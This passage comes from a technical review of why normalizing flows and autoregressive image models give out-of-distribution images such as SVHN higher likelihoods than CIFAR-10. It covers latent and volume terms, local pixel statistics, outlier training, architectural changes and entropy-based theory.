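Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the latent and volume terms separately for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN images had slightly lower latent terms than CIFAR-10 images, as a detector would need, but much higher volume terms, which made their total higher. To test whether the volume term caused this, they trained the constant-volume Glow mentioned earlier, whose coupling layers shift values but never rescale them. The only remaining volume change comes from matrices that mix the channels, and it is the same for every image. SVHN still scored above CIFAR-10, and in this model the difference came entirely from the latent term.

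In an ordinary Glow, the volume term also determines how images rank within a dataset. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by total log-likelihood and by each term alone. The total had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and 0.588 with the latent term, and the two terms had a rank correlation of 0.537 with each other. If we treat these as Pearson correlations, they are consistent with the latent term having a standard deviation across images about 9% as large as the volume term's.

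Lu and colleagues point out that nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in many dimensions lie at about the same distance from the centre, so their log-densities are almost equal. In 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about √3,072 ≈ 55.4.

The single-layer formula gives a more mechanical reason. Suppose a layer predicts a pixel in a smooth area with a typical error of 1 grey level and a pixel in a textured area with a typical error of 8. An ordinary coupling layer can use a different σ for each pixel, while a constant-volume layer has to use the same σ for both. The best shared value is 5.7. The table shows the average contributions in bits.

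| Pixel | Free σ: volume | Free σ: latent | Free σ: total | Fixed σ: volume | Fixed σ: latent | Fixed σ: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth area | 0 | −2.05 | −2.05 | −2.51 | −1.35 | −3.86 |
| Textured area | −3.00 | −2.05 | −5.05 | −2.51 | −2.75 | −5.26 |

The smooth pixel scores higher in both cases. The whole difference comes from the volume term when σ is free and from the latent term when σ is fixed.

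### Simple images near the centre of latent space

In *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) propose that the latent term is the cause, because simple images land in high-density regions of latent space. To test this, they trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10 and scored images whose complexity they controlled. They measured complexity by the size of the image as a losslessly compressed JPEG 2000 file. Some of the images were random noise averaged in blocks, as in Serrà and colleagues' experiment. The others were 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images, which they simplified by averaging blocks of pixels or made more complex by adding small patches of weak noise.

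In all five flows, simpler images had higher latent terms, meaning they landed closer to the centre of the Gaussian. The volume term was also higher for simpler images in the three flows where it varies between images.

Osada and colleagues summarise their explanation in an inequality:

(ε²/L²) (1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ e^C(x)

C(x) is the complexity of the image x, and C₁ is a constant. B is a ball of radius ε around the image's latent point z, with probability P(B). L is the largest factor by which the flow stretches distances near x. For a simple image the right-hand side is small, so L or P(B) has to be large. A large L permits a large volume term. They argue that a large P(B) requires z to lie where the latent density is high.

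The derivation combines a standard bound, Markov's inequality, with a measurement. Osada and colleagues took six block-noise images, drew 1,024 random points from a small ball around each image's latent point, and turned them back into images. The average squared difference between these images and the original grew roughly exponentially with the original's complexity.

The step from P(B) to the centre of latent space is weak. Under a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 1, the largest they used, has a probability of about 10^−4,690 even at the centre. If P(B) refers to the whole latent distribution, then 1 − P(B) is practically 1 for every image, and the inequality constrains only L. But the measured distances don't depend on this derivation, so the finding that simple images are closer to the centre still stands.

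This account does not easily explain SVHN, whose images are simpler than those of CIFAR-10 but have latent points at about the same distance from the centre, 55.4. Osada and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images would normally lie farther out, and that SVHN's simplicity happens to bring its points back to the usual distance. This is hard to test because nobody can observe where the points would lie if the images were less simple.

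The coupling layers suggest why visually different images can lie at similar distances from the centre of the latent space. In a single layer, the squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its σ². This sum stays near 3,072 when the errors are about as large as the predicted widths σ, whether those widths are large or small. SVHN's smooth patches probably produce both small errors and small widths. Errors smaller than the widths move z towards the centre, as may happen with flat blocks, and larger errors move it away, as with added noise.

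### Whether the two accounts are compatible

The measurements are compatible. Osada and colleagues compared how strongly the latent term responds to complexity in different architectures. The response is weakest in Glow. It is stronger in iResNet and ResFlow, which limit how far the network can stretch distances, and strongest in constant-volume Glow and IDF, a flow for whole numbers whose volume term is always zero. We would expect this pattern from the single-layer example, because whatever the volume term can't absorb has to go into the latent term. Lu and colleagues' correlation of 0.537 between the two terms also fits, since it means that both tend to be high for the same images.

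A change of variables can remove the concentration of density in latent space without changing any image's likelihood. This is hard to reconcile with the argument by Osada and colleagues that the concentration causes the mismatch between likelihood and visual content, and that no choice of architecture removes it. Passing each coordinate of z through the Gaussian cumulative distribution function makes each coordinate uniform between 0 and 1. Every image then has a latent term of exactly zero, and the volume term of the extended network equals the old total, so SVHN still scores above CIFAR-10.

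The effect therefore doesn't require a concentrated latent density. It doesn't require a varying volume term either, because constant-volume Glow shows the same inversion. The same density can be split into these two terms in many ways, depending on how the network computes it.

### Coarse and fine scales

Glow processes an image in stages. After the first group of layers, part of the output leaves the network as a finished piece of z, and the rest goes on to another group at half the resolution. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, used a Glow with three such scales, on grids of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4. Scale i receives the values h_{i−1} and outputs y_i, which contains the finished piece z_i. It contributes

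c_i(x) = log p_z(z_i) + log |det(∂y_i/∂h_{i−1})|

to the log-likelihood, so each scale has its own latent and volume terms. If every split is even, as is usual, the last scale produces 768 of the 3,072 latent values.

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow models on different datasets and compared their scores for the same images. The full log-likelihoods had an average correlation of 0.99 between models, so the choice of training data hardly affected how the images ranked. The contributions of the last scale had a correlation of only 0.26, but they varied much less between images than those of the earlier scales, which therefore account for most of the variation in the total.

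The last scale contains more information about content. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the first two pieces of z from an SVHN image with the last piece from a CIFAR-10 image, and vice versa, and mapped the results back to images. The last piece determined what the picture showed. When they held the last piece fixed and changed the others to raise the likelihood, the global shape remained but the fine structure blurred.

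The table shows the AUROC of each part of the log-likelihood in detecting unfamiliar images, for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of photographs of rooms and buildings.

| Part of the log-likelihood | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scales | 0.088 | 0.517 | 0.693 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.070 | 0.507 | 0.703 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.135 | 0.535 | 0.565 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.929 | 0.600 | 0.828 |

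The last scale almost completely reverses the result for SVHN. On CIFAR-100, whose image statistics are similar to those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC rises only from 0.52 to 0.60. This suggests that this part of the score does not measure what a picture shows, and much of the improvement on SVHN may come from differences in coarse layout and colour.

### Simple statistics that reproduce the score

Schirrmeister and colleagues also tried to predict Glow's scores from local statistics alone. They subtracted the average of the surrounding 3 × 3 pixels from each pixel, estimated how common each difference is, and added up the log-probabilities over the image. The sum had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the scores of full Glows, though it isn't a proper likelihood because it uses every pixel several times. For small Glows trained on 8 × 8-pixel patches, the correlations with the full Glows' scores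 were above 0.95.

Another test separated the strength of an image's patterns from their position. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The combined image looks much more like the one that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the amplitude image and below 0.05 with that of the phase image.

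If a Gaussian model has the same statistics everywhere in the image, its log-likelihood depends only on the image's Fourier amplitudes, apart from effects of the borders and the average colour. Glow is far more flexible, yet much of its ranking of images follows the same amplitude information.

Convolutional networks, which combine nearby values, probably contribute to this. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions in Glow with fully connected layers and trained it on FashionMNIST. The AUROC for detecting MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the model fit FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing convolutions from the effect of a poor fit.

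### How much a small window recovers

In an autoregressive model, one can limit which pixels the network uses for each prediction and measure the loss directly. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* compares an ordinary PixelCNN-type model with a local version that predicts each pixel from a small window. With a horizon of h, the window contains the h preceding pixels in the same row and, in each of the h rows above, the 2h + 1 pixels centred on the predicted pixel's column, for a total of 24 pixels at h = 3. Only the first layer combines neighbouring pixels, so later layers can't widen the window.

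When both are trained on CIFAR-10, the local model with h = 3 scores 3.25 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images, and the full model scores 3.12. Both score 2.13 on SVHN. On CelebA, the local model scores 3.35 and the full model 3.33. What the full model learned beyond the 24-pixel window therefore lowers its score by 0.13 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images, or about 400 bits per image, but by at most 0.02 bits per dimension on the other two datasets.

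The paper also varied the window for models trained on FashionMNIST. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Horizon h | Pixels in the window | FashionMNIST | MNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.17 | 1.54 | 2.54 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.93 | 1.48 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 24 | 2.89 | 1.49 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.88 | 1.50 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 60 | 2.88 | 1.51 | 2.47 |
| Full model | All earlier pixels | 2.78 | 1.50 | 2.48 |

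A model limited to a window of four pixels comes within 0.39 bits per dimension of the full model on FashionMNIST. Beyond 12 pixels, widening the window improves performance on the training dataset and slightly worsens it on the others. The paper concludes that longer-range patterns are specific to a dataset and that learning them harms performance on other datasets. But the harm is small, at most 0.03 bits per dimension on MNIST. For similar models on colour images, the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.02 between training runs.

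Local statistics transfer well enough to be useful for compression. A lossless compressor built from the paper's local model was trained only on 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 images, then applied to full-size ImageNet photographs. It needed 3.24 bits per dimension, compared with 3.51 for the conventional format FLIF and 5.12 for PNG. The whole network takes up 2.75 megabytes.

Local statistics vary between photographs. In the paper, the compressor used 3.51 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images when trained on 32 × 32 ImageNet, compared with 3.25 when trained on CIFAR-10. On 32 × 32 ImageNet images, it used 4.02 bits when trained on CIFAR-10 and 3.82 when trained on ImageNet. These increases of 0.26 and 0.20 bits are larger than the 0.13 bits that longer-range patterns save on CIFAR-10. Different methods of shrinking the photographs may explain part of the increases. A model limited to a small window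 of pixels can therefore detect some changes of dataset, but the differences it detects may have nothing to do with visual content.

### Dividing out the local part

The paper next subtracted the local model's log-likelihood from the full model's:

score(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_local(x)

This measures how many bits the longer-range patterns save on a given image. The average is about 400 for a CIFAR-10 image, about 60 for a CelebA face and almost zero for an image of a house number. The AUROCs improved in every comparison.

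| Training data | OOD dataset | Full likelihood | Local part divided out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.361 | 1.000 |

The paper interprets the ratio p_full/p_local as the unnormalized density of a "non-local" model. This is true by definition, because one can divide any two densities that are never zero. The ratio also depends on the size of the local model's window, and with a window as large as the image, it would be 1 everywhere and detect nothing. The paper leaves out CIFAR-100 because some of its classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so these results don't show how well the ratio works when the fine detail of two datasets matches. Other likelihood ratios replace the local model with a conventional compressor or with a model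 trained on more varied images.

The inversion comes from local statistics. Under the local model, SVHN scores 1.12 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10. Longer-range patterns reduce this lead by only 0.13, to 0.99, which is too little to reverse the ranking.

### Differences between model families

Flows and autoregressive models both gain most of their likelihood by predicting pixels from nearby pixels, but a checkerboard layer in a flow can use neighbours on all sides, while an autoregressive model can use only earlier ones. Following Nielsen and Winther, Osada and colleagues treat PixelCNN++ as a single-layer flow with a volume term of zero. They find that its scores vary with image complexity much as those of constant-volume flows do.

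Assigning the whole score to the latent term is a convention here too. If an autoregressive model predicts each value with a single Gaussian of mean μ and width s, it is also a flow that maps x to (x − μ)/s, and the widths then make up the volume term.

The families differ more before training. Lu and colleagues found that the rankings from untrained and trained Glow models correlate at 0.48, while the correlations for iGPT and PixelCNN++ are only 0.03 and 0.02. They infer that Glow's architecture already favours simple images, but its usual initialization may be enough to explain the result. Glow's coupling layers normally start out barely changing their input, so an untrained Glow scores an image much as a Gaussian over the colour values would, and such a Gaussian favours low-contrast images.

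There is less evidence for other families of models. Schirrmeister and colleagues cite earlier work on a deep VAE whose higher layers of hidden code detected anomalies better than its lower layers, much like the last scale of Glow. They also cite a study that approximated densities for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images without computing a likelihood. In that study, the latent term reflected similarity in content better than the full density did. The division of the code in diffusion models, described earlier, is consistent with these results, since more than half of the code describes differences that nobody can see.

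### From contribution to cause

A perfect model might also get most of its score from local statistics, so their dominance in these measurements is not evidence of a defect. Most of the bits needed to store a photograph describe local detail, so any good compressor has to devote most of its code to that detail.

Better modelling of CIFAR-10 wouldn't necessarily remove the inversion either. If a new model matched the best compressor at 2.37 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and SVHN stayed at 2.13, SVHN would still have the higher likelihood. A model that had learned what CIFAR-10 images depict might give house numbers a far lower likelihood, but we can't determine how much lower by breaking down an existing model's score.

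Testing for a cause requires changing part of the model and retraining it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained models with new masks and with narrower networks inside the coupling layers. These changes improved the ranking of familiar images but did not always correct it.

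## What changes when the training data, objective or architecture change

If smooth images score high because the training set contains many of them, removing them from it should change the ranking. If the objective or the architecture causes the high scores, the ranking should change when that is changed instead.

### Training only on the most complex images

Lu and colleagues retrained Glow, iGPT and PixelCNN++, three of the models they had used to rank the CIFAR-10 test images. They trained them first on the lowest-scoring tenth of the training set, and then on the single lowest-scoring image, which was the same for all three models. The table shows the rank correlation of each new ranking with the original one. The retrained models have two values because Lu and colleagues tested them at two widely separated points in training.

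| Model | Untrained | Lowest-scoring 10% | Single image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.84 |
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

A model trained on the lowest-scoring tenth of CIFAR-10, which consists of the busiest, most textured images, still gives smooth test images the highest scores. As in the SVHN result, unfamiliar images score above images that resemble the training data. Differences in how people collected or shrank the photographs can't explain this, because all the images come from CIFAR-10.

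Architecture alone doesn't produce the order either, at least in iGPT and PixelCNN++, whose untrained rankings are unrelated to their final ones. Training iGPT on one complex picture is enough to raise the correlation with its final ranking to about 0.95. Glow has part of the order before training. The rankings from its versions trained on a single image correlate at 0.70 and 0.75 with the untrained network's ranking, so some of their agreement with the original ranking may come from initialization.

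A model trained on a textured picture can learn to score smooth ones higher. Suppose it learns to predict each value from neighbouring pixels to within about 20 grey levels, and always uses a Gaussian with that standard deviation. Compared with perfect predictions, errors of 20 levels raise the negative log-likelihood by 0.72 bits per value, and errors of 5 levels raise it by 0.05 bits. A smooth image with errors of 5 levels therefore scores better by about 0.68 bits per dimension, although the training data contained nothing like it. Textured photographs also have some smooth patches, from which a network can learn to make narrower predictions.

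PixelCNN++ is an exception when trained on a single image, because it then ranks test images more by how closely they match that image's colours and texture. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model's convolutional design makes it especially prone to overfitting local appearance. So the training data can determine the ranking, but here it does so only in an extreme case.

Replacing the whole training dataset also has little effect on how a Glow ranks images by likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues showed this with Glows trained on different colour datasets. Even between Glows trained on FashionMNIST and MNIST, the likelihoods had a rank correlation of 0.85.

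Lu and colleagues conclude that the likelihood ranking a model learns can be largely independent of its training distribution. Their results rule out an abundance of simple training images as the explanation. They don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data, because every trained model in the comparison learned from at least one photograph, and neighbouring pixels are related in all photographs. Training the same networks on random static, where neighbouring pixels are unrelated, would separate the two effects better.

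### Training on noisy copies

Li and Kluger changed the objective to reduce the sensitivity that their one-level noise test had revealed. Their method, noise-conditional maximum likelihood, trains a network on images with many different strengths of noise and supplies the strength t as an extra input. It maximizes

average over t of [average over images with noise t of log p(x | t)]

Setting t = 0 gives the density for clean images. The strongest noise added to the colour values has a standard deviation of about 10. Li and Kluger tried three noise schedules from diffusion models, called variance exploding (VE), sub-variance preserving (sub-VP) and variance preserving (VP). The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for their network, NCPN, at t = 0 in bits per dimension.

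| Training | π = 0 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | Rise | FID of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 1.08 | 46.72 |
| VE noise | 2.87 | 3.75 | 3.95 | 1.08 | 32.71 |
| Sub-VP noise | 2.95 | 3.69 | 3.94 | 0.99 | 23.42 |
| VP noise | 3.20 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 0.71 | 12.09 |

A smaller rise in bits per dimension from clean to noisy images does not always mean a better model. VP training reduces the rise by 0.37, but 0.29 of that comes from a worse score on clean images and only 0.08 from a better score on noisy ones. VE training improves both scores and leaves the rise unchanged. On ImageNet 64, it increases the rise from 0.39 to 0.53 because the clean score improves more than the noisy one.

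The gain is more convincing on CelebA faces, where the ordinary model's score rose the most. VP training lowers the score at π = 1 from 4.35 to 3.67 but worsens the clean score from 2.25 to 2.48.

These improvements at t = 0 surprised Li and Kluger. The network receives the noise strength as an input, so it could treat clean images as a separate problem and behave like an ordinary model. Li and Kluger suggest that its limited capacity prevents this, so what it learns from noisy images also affects its predictions for clean ones.

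The samples improve greatly, but training is only part of the reason. Li and Kluger also changed the sampler so that it first generates a noisy image and then removes the noise by following the gradient of the log-density, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.

Noise-conditional training changes how sensitive the score is to invisible detail, though Li and Kluger stress that their models are "by no means robust". They did not test the models on unfamiliar datasets. Wider predictions should shrink the advantage of smooth images, but there is no reason to expect them to reverse the order.

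### Training against outliers

Lack of capacity does not explain why a flow fails to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the log-likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, until the second log-likelihood fell below a threshold (−100,000 nats for colour images, or about 47 bits per dimension). The flow clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in the pair it was trained to score higher.

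Training a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from one dataset didn't separate it from others. A flow trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and CelebA low ones still scored SVHN about as high as CIFAR-10. When the flow was trained to give SVHN low likelihoods instead, CelebA's stayed as high as CIFAR-10's.

Ordinary maximum likelihood barely rewards such a separation. Consider a mixture of a good CIFAR-10 model, weighted at 99%, and a good SVHN model, weighted at 1%. Compared with the CIFAR-10 model alone, the mixture lowers the log-likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.0145 bits, too little for any test set to reveal. As in Theis and colleagues' mixture, the 1% weight has little effect, lowering the log-likelihood of an SVHN image by at most 0.002 bits per dimension compared with the SVHN model alone. The mixture would therefore have near-perfect likelihood on CIFAR-10 and still score SVHN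 house numbers far above CIFAR-10 animals.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove a related result. For any bounded density and finite training set, there is another density that matches the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Their construction takes the extra probability from everywhere else, so unlike the mixture, it would fit new images from the training source very poorly. They conclude that a flow's inductive biases, the assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure, determine which unfamiliar images score high.

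Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a much more varied set of outliers. They took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it for two more passes with outliers. These came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the large web collection from which both CIFAR datasets come, without the images that also appear in CIFAR. For each pair of a training image and an outlier, the added loss is

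max{0, N + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out)}

where nll is the negative log-likelihood and N the number of pixels. The loss reaches zero once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds the training image's by at least N.

Schirrmeister and colleagues tried this margin loss on Glow and compared it with one of their own. Theirs uses a second Glow, trained on the varied collection, with density p_g. For each outlier x, the loss is

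−λ log σ([log p_g(x) − log p_in(x)] / T)

where p_in is the density of the model under training, σ is the logistic function, and λ and T are constants. It pushes the outlier's score under the CIFAR-10 model below its score under the general model. The table gives AUROCs for the plain likelihood of the CIFAR-10 model, before and after training with outliers.

| OOD dataset | PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++, margin loss | Glow | Glow, margin loss | Glow, two-model loss |
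|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |

The two-model loss probably works better because it compares two scores for the same image. The margin loss compares two different images, so a smooth outlier has to score lower than a textured training image, and the network has to overcome the whole difference in complexity. Schirrmeister and colleagues also found that training with the margin loss was much less stable.

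CIFAR-100 is the most informative row because its fine detail closely matches CIFAR-10's. An AUROC of 0.85 there means that the network has learned to use some of what the pictures show, so outlier training changes the score itself and doesn't just correct it for house numbers. However, the CIFAR-100 images come from the same collection as the outliers, which makes them a fairly easy test of generalization.

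The AUROCs also make the detectors look better than they would be in use. If set to catch 95% of SVHN images, the PixelCNN++ of Hendrycks and colleagues would still wrongly flag 87% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99% before. If set to catch 95% of CIFAR-100 images, it would wrongly flag 90% of CIFAR-10 images.

The variety of the outliers matters, as one would expect from the results of Kirichenko and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training images with added Gaussian noise didn't work as outliers for complex datasets. They measured the effect of variety with a CIFAR-10 classifier, using CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. The classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. By contrast, cutting Tiny Images down to 50,000 pictures made almost no difference.

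### Rebuilding the coupling layers

Unlike outlier training, changing the architecture doesn't require examples of what to reject, so it is a better test of whether the way coupling layers predict hidden pixels causes the inversion. Kirichenko and colleagues' standard RealNVP has an AUROC of 0.108 for detecting MNIST after training on FashionMNIST, and 0.063 for detecting SVHN after training on CelebA. They published log-likelihood histograms for the redesigned versions, but no AUROCs.

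They first compared three masks in flows of the same size, with eight coupling layers each. The first was the usual checkerboard. The second, the horizontal mask, hides the top or bottom half of the image but still allows co-adaptation between layers. The third, the cycle mask, hinders co-adaptation by dividing the image into quadrants and updating each quadrant from the previous one, so information about a quadrant has to pass through several layers before it can help predict the same quadrant.

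| Mask | Trained on FashionMNIST | Trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | MNIST higher | SVHN higher |
| Horizontal | MNIST higher, by less | SVHN higher, by less |
| Cycle | FashionMNIST higher | SVHN slightly higher |

They also tried keeping the ordinary masks and narrowing the network that computes the shifts and widths. Two extra layers in the middle of this network compress its intermediate output to l numbers and then expand it again, so a small l prevents the network from copying fine detail. Flows trained on FashionMNIST with l = 100, 50 and 10 all assigned higher likelihoods to FashionMNIST than to MNIST, and the two datasets were more clearly separated at 50 and 10 than at 100. Reducing l lowered the likelihood of MNIST and left that of FashionMNIST unchanged. For flows trained on CelebA with l between 30 and 150, the ranking improved, but SVHN still scored slightly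 higher than CelebA.

The bottleneck also changed the flow's internal predictions in the desired way. With l = 10, the layers could no longer accurately predict the hidden pixels of an MNIST digit, and the shifts and widths that the middle layers predicted for a digit looked like pictures of clothing.

The bottleneck result is the best architectural evidence that easy local prediction causes the inversion, because narrowing the bottleneck didn't worsen the score on the training dataset. The fully connected Glow of Schirrmeister and colleagues is harder to interpret because it fit its training data much worse. But the shared order did disappear, with a rank correlation of −0.2 between the fully connected Glow trained on FashionMNIST and the one trained on MNIST, compared with 0.85 for the convolutional pair.

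These redesigns change the bias itself, without training on outliers. So far they have worked only on small grey images. Faces contain much more local detail, and a network that can't use it loses most of what makes a flow's likelihood high.

### A latent distribution with separate peaks

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, changed the prior, which is the distribution in latent space. The usual prior is a Gaussian with a single peak, but pictures of clothing form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. A continuous invertible map can't split one connected region into two, so the model has to assign some density to the space between the clusters, and unfamiliar images may fall there.

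A small flow trained on two clusters of points in a plane illustrates this. With a single-peaked prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the data and −4.87 for points near the origin, where there are almost no data. With a two-peaked prior, the average for points near the origin dropped to −40.11.

They then trained VAEs and Glows on only the trousers and sneakers of FashionMNIST, and assigned each class to its own peak by hand. In Glow, the peaks lay at −50 and +50 along one latent coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits, where higher values mean better detection.

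| Prior | Training images | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | Trousers and sneakers | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| One peak | Trousers only | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| One peak | Sneakers only | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Two peaks | Trousers and sneakers | 2,822 | 2,680 |

Training on a single class changes the digits' score much less than adding a second peak does, so greater variety in the training data is not the main reason digits score so well with a single peak.

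In Glow, a digit that lands halfway between the peaks is 50 standard deviations from each, which lowers its log-likelihood by 50²/2 = 1,250 nats. If the table is in nats, this one coordinate could account for nearly all of the increase of 1,308. The coordinate then works like a classifier for trousers and sneakers, and digits belong to neither class. Moving the peaks further apart makes the penalty larger, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the likelihood of MNIST depends strongly on this distance, while the likelihood of the clothing hardly does.

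A distribution with thinner tails, proportional to exp(−(|z − μ|/α)⁴), could also bring the peaks closer together. At seven standard deviations from the centre, its exponent is about −274, compared with −24.5 for a Gaussian.

A multi-peaked prior needs data that fall into a few compact clusters. With four classes of clothing, it reduced the problem but did not remove it. Whole CIFAR-10 classes were too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi used one cluster of similar images from each of two classes. Even then, the second peak lowered SVHN's likelihood only a little in Glow. The prior therefore helps where the clusters are known in advance. It penalises images that belong to none of them, but the rest of the score can still be higher for simple images.

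### Adding a high-frequency channel

In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models*, Cai and Li (2022) add a fourth channel to the input images to emphasize high frequencies. They argue that density models depend too much on backgrounds, and that high frequencies carry the outlines of objects. To make the channel, they convert each image to grey and subtract a blurred copy. They then train the model on all four channels.

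The colour channels completely determine the fourth channel, so an exact model would assign the four-channel image the same probability as the original. The extra channel can affect the likelihood ranking only because the networks don't fully learn how to compute it from the others.

Cai and Li also subtract the image's PNG file size from its negative log-likelihood, a correction for complexity that Serrà and colleagues proposed. The effect of the new channel is therefore the difference between the last two columns of the table. The models were trained on CIFAR-10.

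| Model | OOD dataset | Likelihood | With PNG correction | With PNG correction and extra channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | SVHN | 0.070 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| Glow | LSUN | 0.890 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.129 | 0.737 | 0.831 |
| PixelCNN++ | LSUN | 0.852 | 0.640 | 0.569 |
| VAE | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.907 | 0.854 |
| VAE | LSUN | 0.926 | 0.174 | 0.449 |

The PNG correction improves detection of SVHN and ruins detection of LSUN, whose images are more complex. In Glow and PixelCNN++, the extra channel improves SVHN detection further and makes LSUN detection even worse. In the VAE, it partly reverses the correction's effects, so LSUN detection improves and SVHN detection gets worse.

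This pattern suggests that the extra channel mostly changes how strongly the score favours simple or complex images, without making the score depend more on their content. The average AUROC over nine OOD datasets rises from 0.727 to 0.802 for Glow, from 0.877 to 0.926 for PixelCNN++ and from 0.798 to 0.906 for the VAE. But seven of the nine datasets are house numbers, plain colours, or grey pictures of characters and clothing, so for Glow and PixelCNN++ a stronger correction against simple images raises the average even though results on LSUN get worse.

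## What theory says about a perfect density model

Every model in these experiments fits its training data imperfectly, so the results do not show what a perfect model would do. A perfect model would give each image its density under the distribution that produced the training images. If SVHN scored above CIFAR-10 under a perfect model of CIFAR-10, no improvement in density modelling could make the raw likelihood a reliable detector of out-of-distribution images. If SVHN scored lower, its higher scores in these experiments would be due to modelling error.

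Let P be the source of the training images, Q the source of the unfamiliar ones and M the model, with densities p, q and m. A perfect model has m = p.

### Entropy against KL divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that even a perfect model can rank the two sources the wrong way round. They apply the split of an average score into entropy and KL divergence to images from Q:

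E_Q[log m] = E_Q[log(m/q)] + E_Q[log q] = −KL(Q‖M) − H(Q)

where E_Q is the average over images from Q. The average for P is −KL(P‖M) − H(P). The unfamiliar images therefore score higher on average when

H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M)

If the model M is perfect, KL(P‖M) is zero and KL(Q‖M) equals KL(Q‖P). Samples from Q then get a higher average log-likelihood than samples from P whenever the entropy of P exceeds that of Q by more than KL(Q‖P). CIFAR-10 presumably has higher entropy than SVHN because it is much more complex.

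The earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example can be extended to 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. P is a standard Gaussian, and Q has the same centre but half the standard deviation. The entropy of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation s is log s + 1.419 nats, so halving s lowers it by log 2 = 0.693. The KL divergence per dimension is log 2 + 0.25/2 − 1/2 = 0.318.

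| Quantity | Nats per dimension | Nats in 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy gap, H(P) − H(Q) | 0.693 | 2,129 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.318 | 977 |
| Lead of Q under the true density of P | 0.375 | 1,152 |

An average says little about single images if scores vary widely, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add a second step. Draw one image from each source and let Z be the score of Q's image minus that of P's. If Z has a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ, Chebyshev's inequality gives

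probability that Z > 0 ≥ 1 − σ²/μ²

In the Gaussian example, μ is 1,152 nats. σ is only 40 nats because the variations in 3,072 independent coordinates largely cancel. The sample from Q therefore scores higher in at least 99.87% of pairs, and a detector that flags low-density samples has an AUROC below 0.0013.

Likelihood scores vary much more for photographs. Under one Glow model, SVHN images score an average of 1.075 bits per dimension higher than CIFAR-10 images. For another Glow model, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.083, which means that the SVHN image scores higher in about 92% of pairs. If the two models are comparable and the score difference Z is roughly Gaussian, its standard deviation σ is about 0.78 bits per dimension, 40 times its value in the example. Chebyshev's inequality would then guarantee only that SVHN scores higher in at least 48% of pairs.

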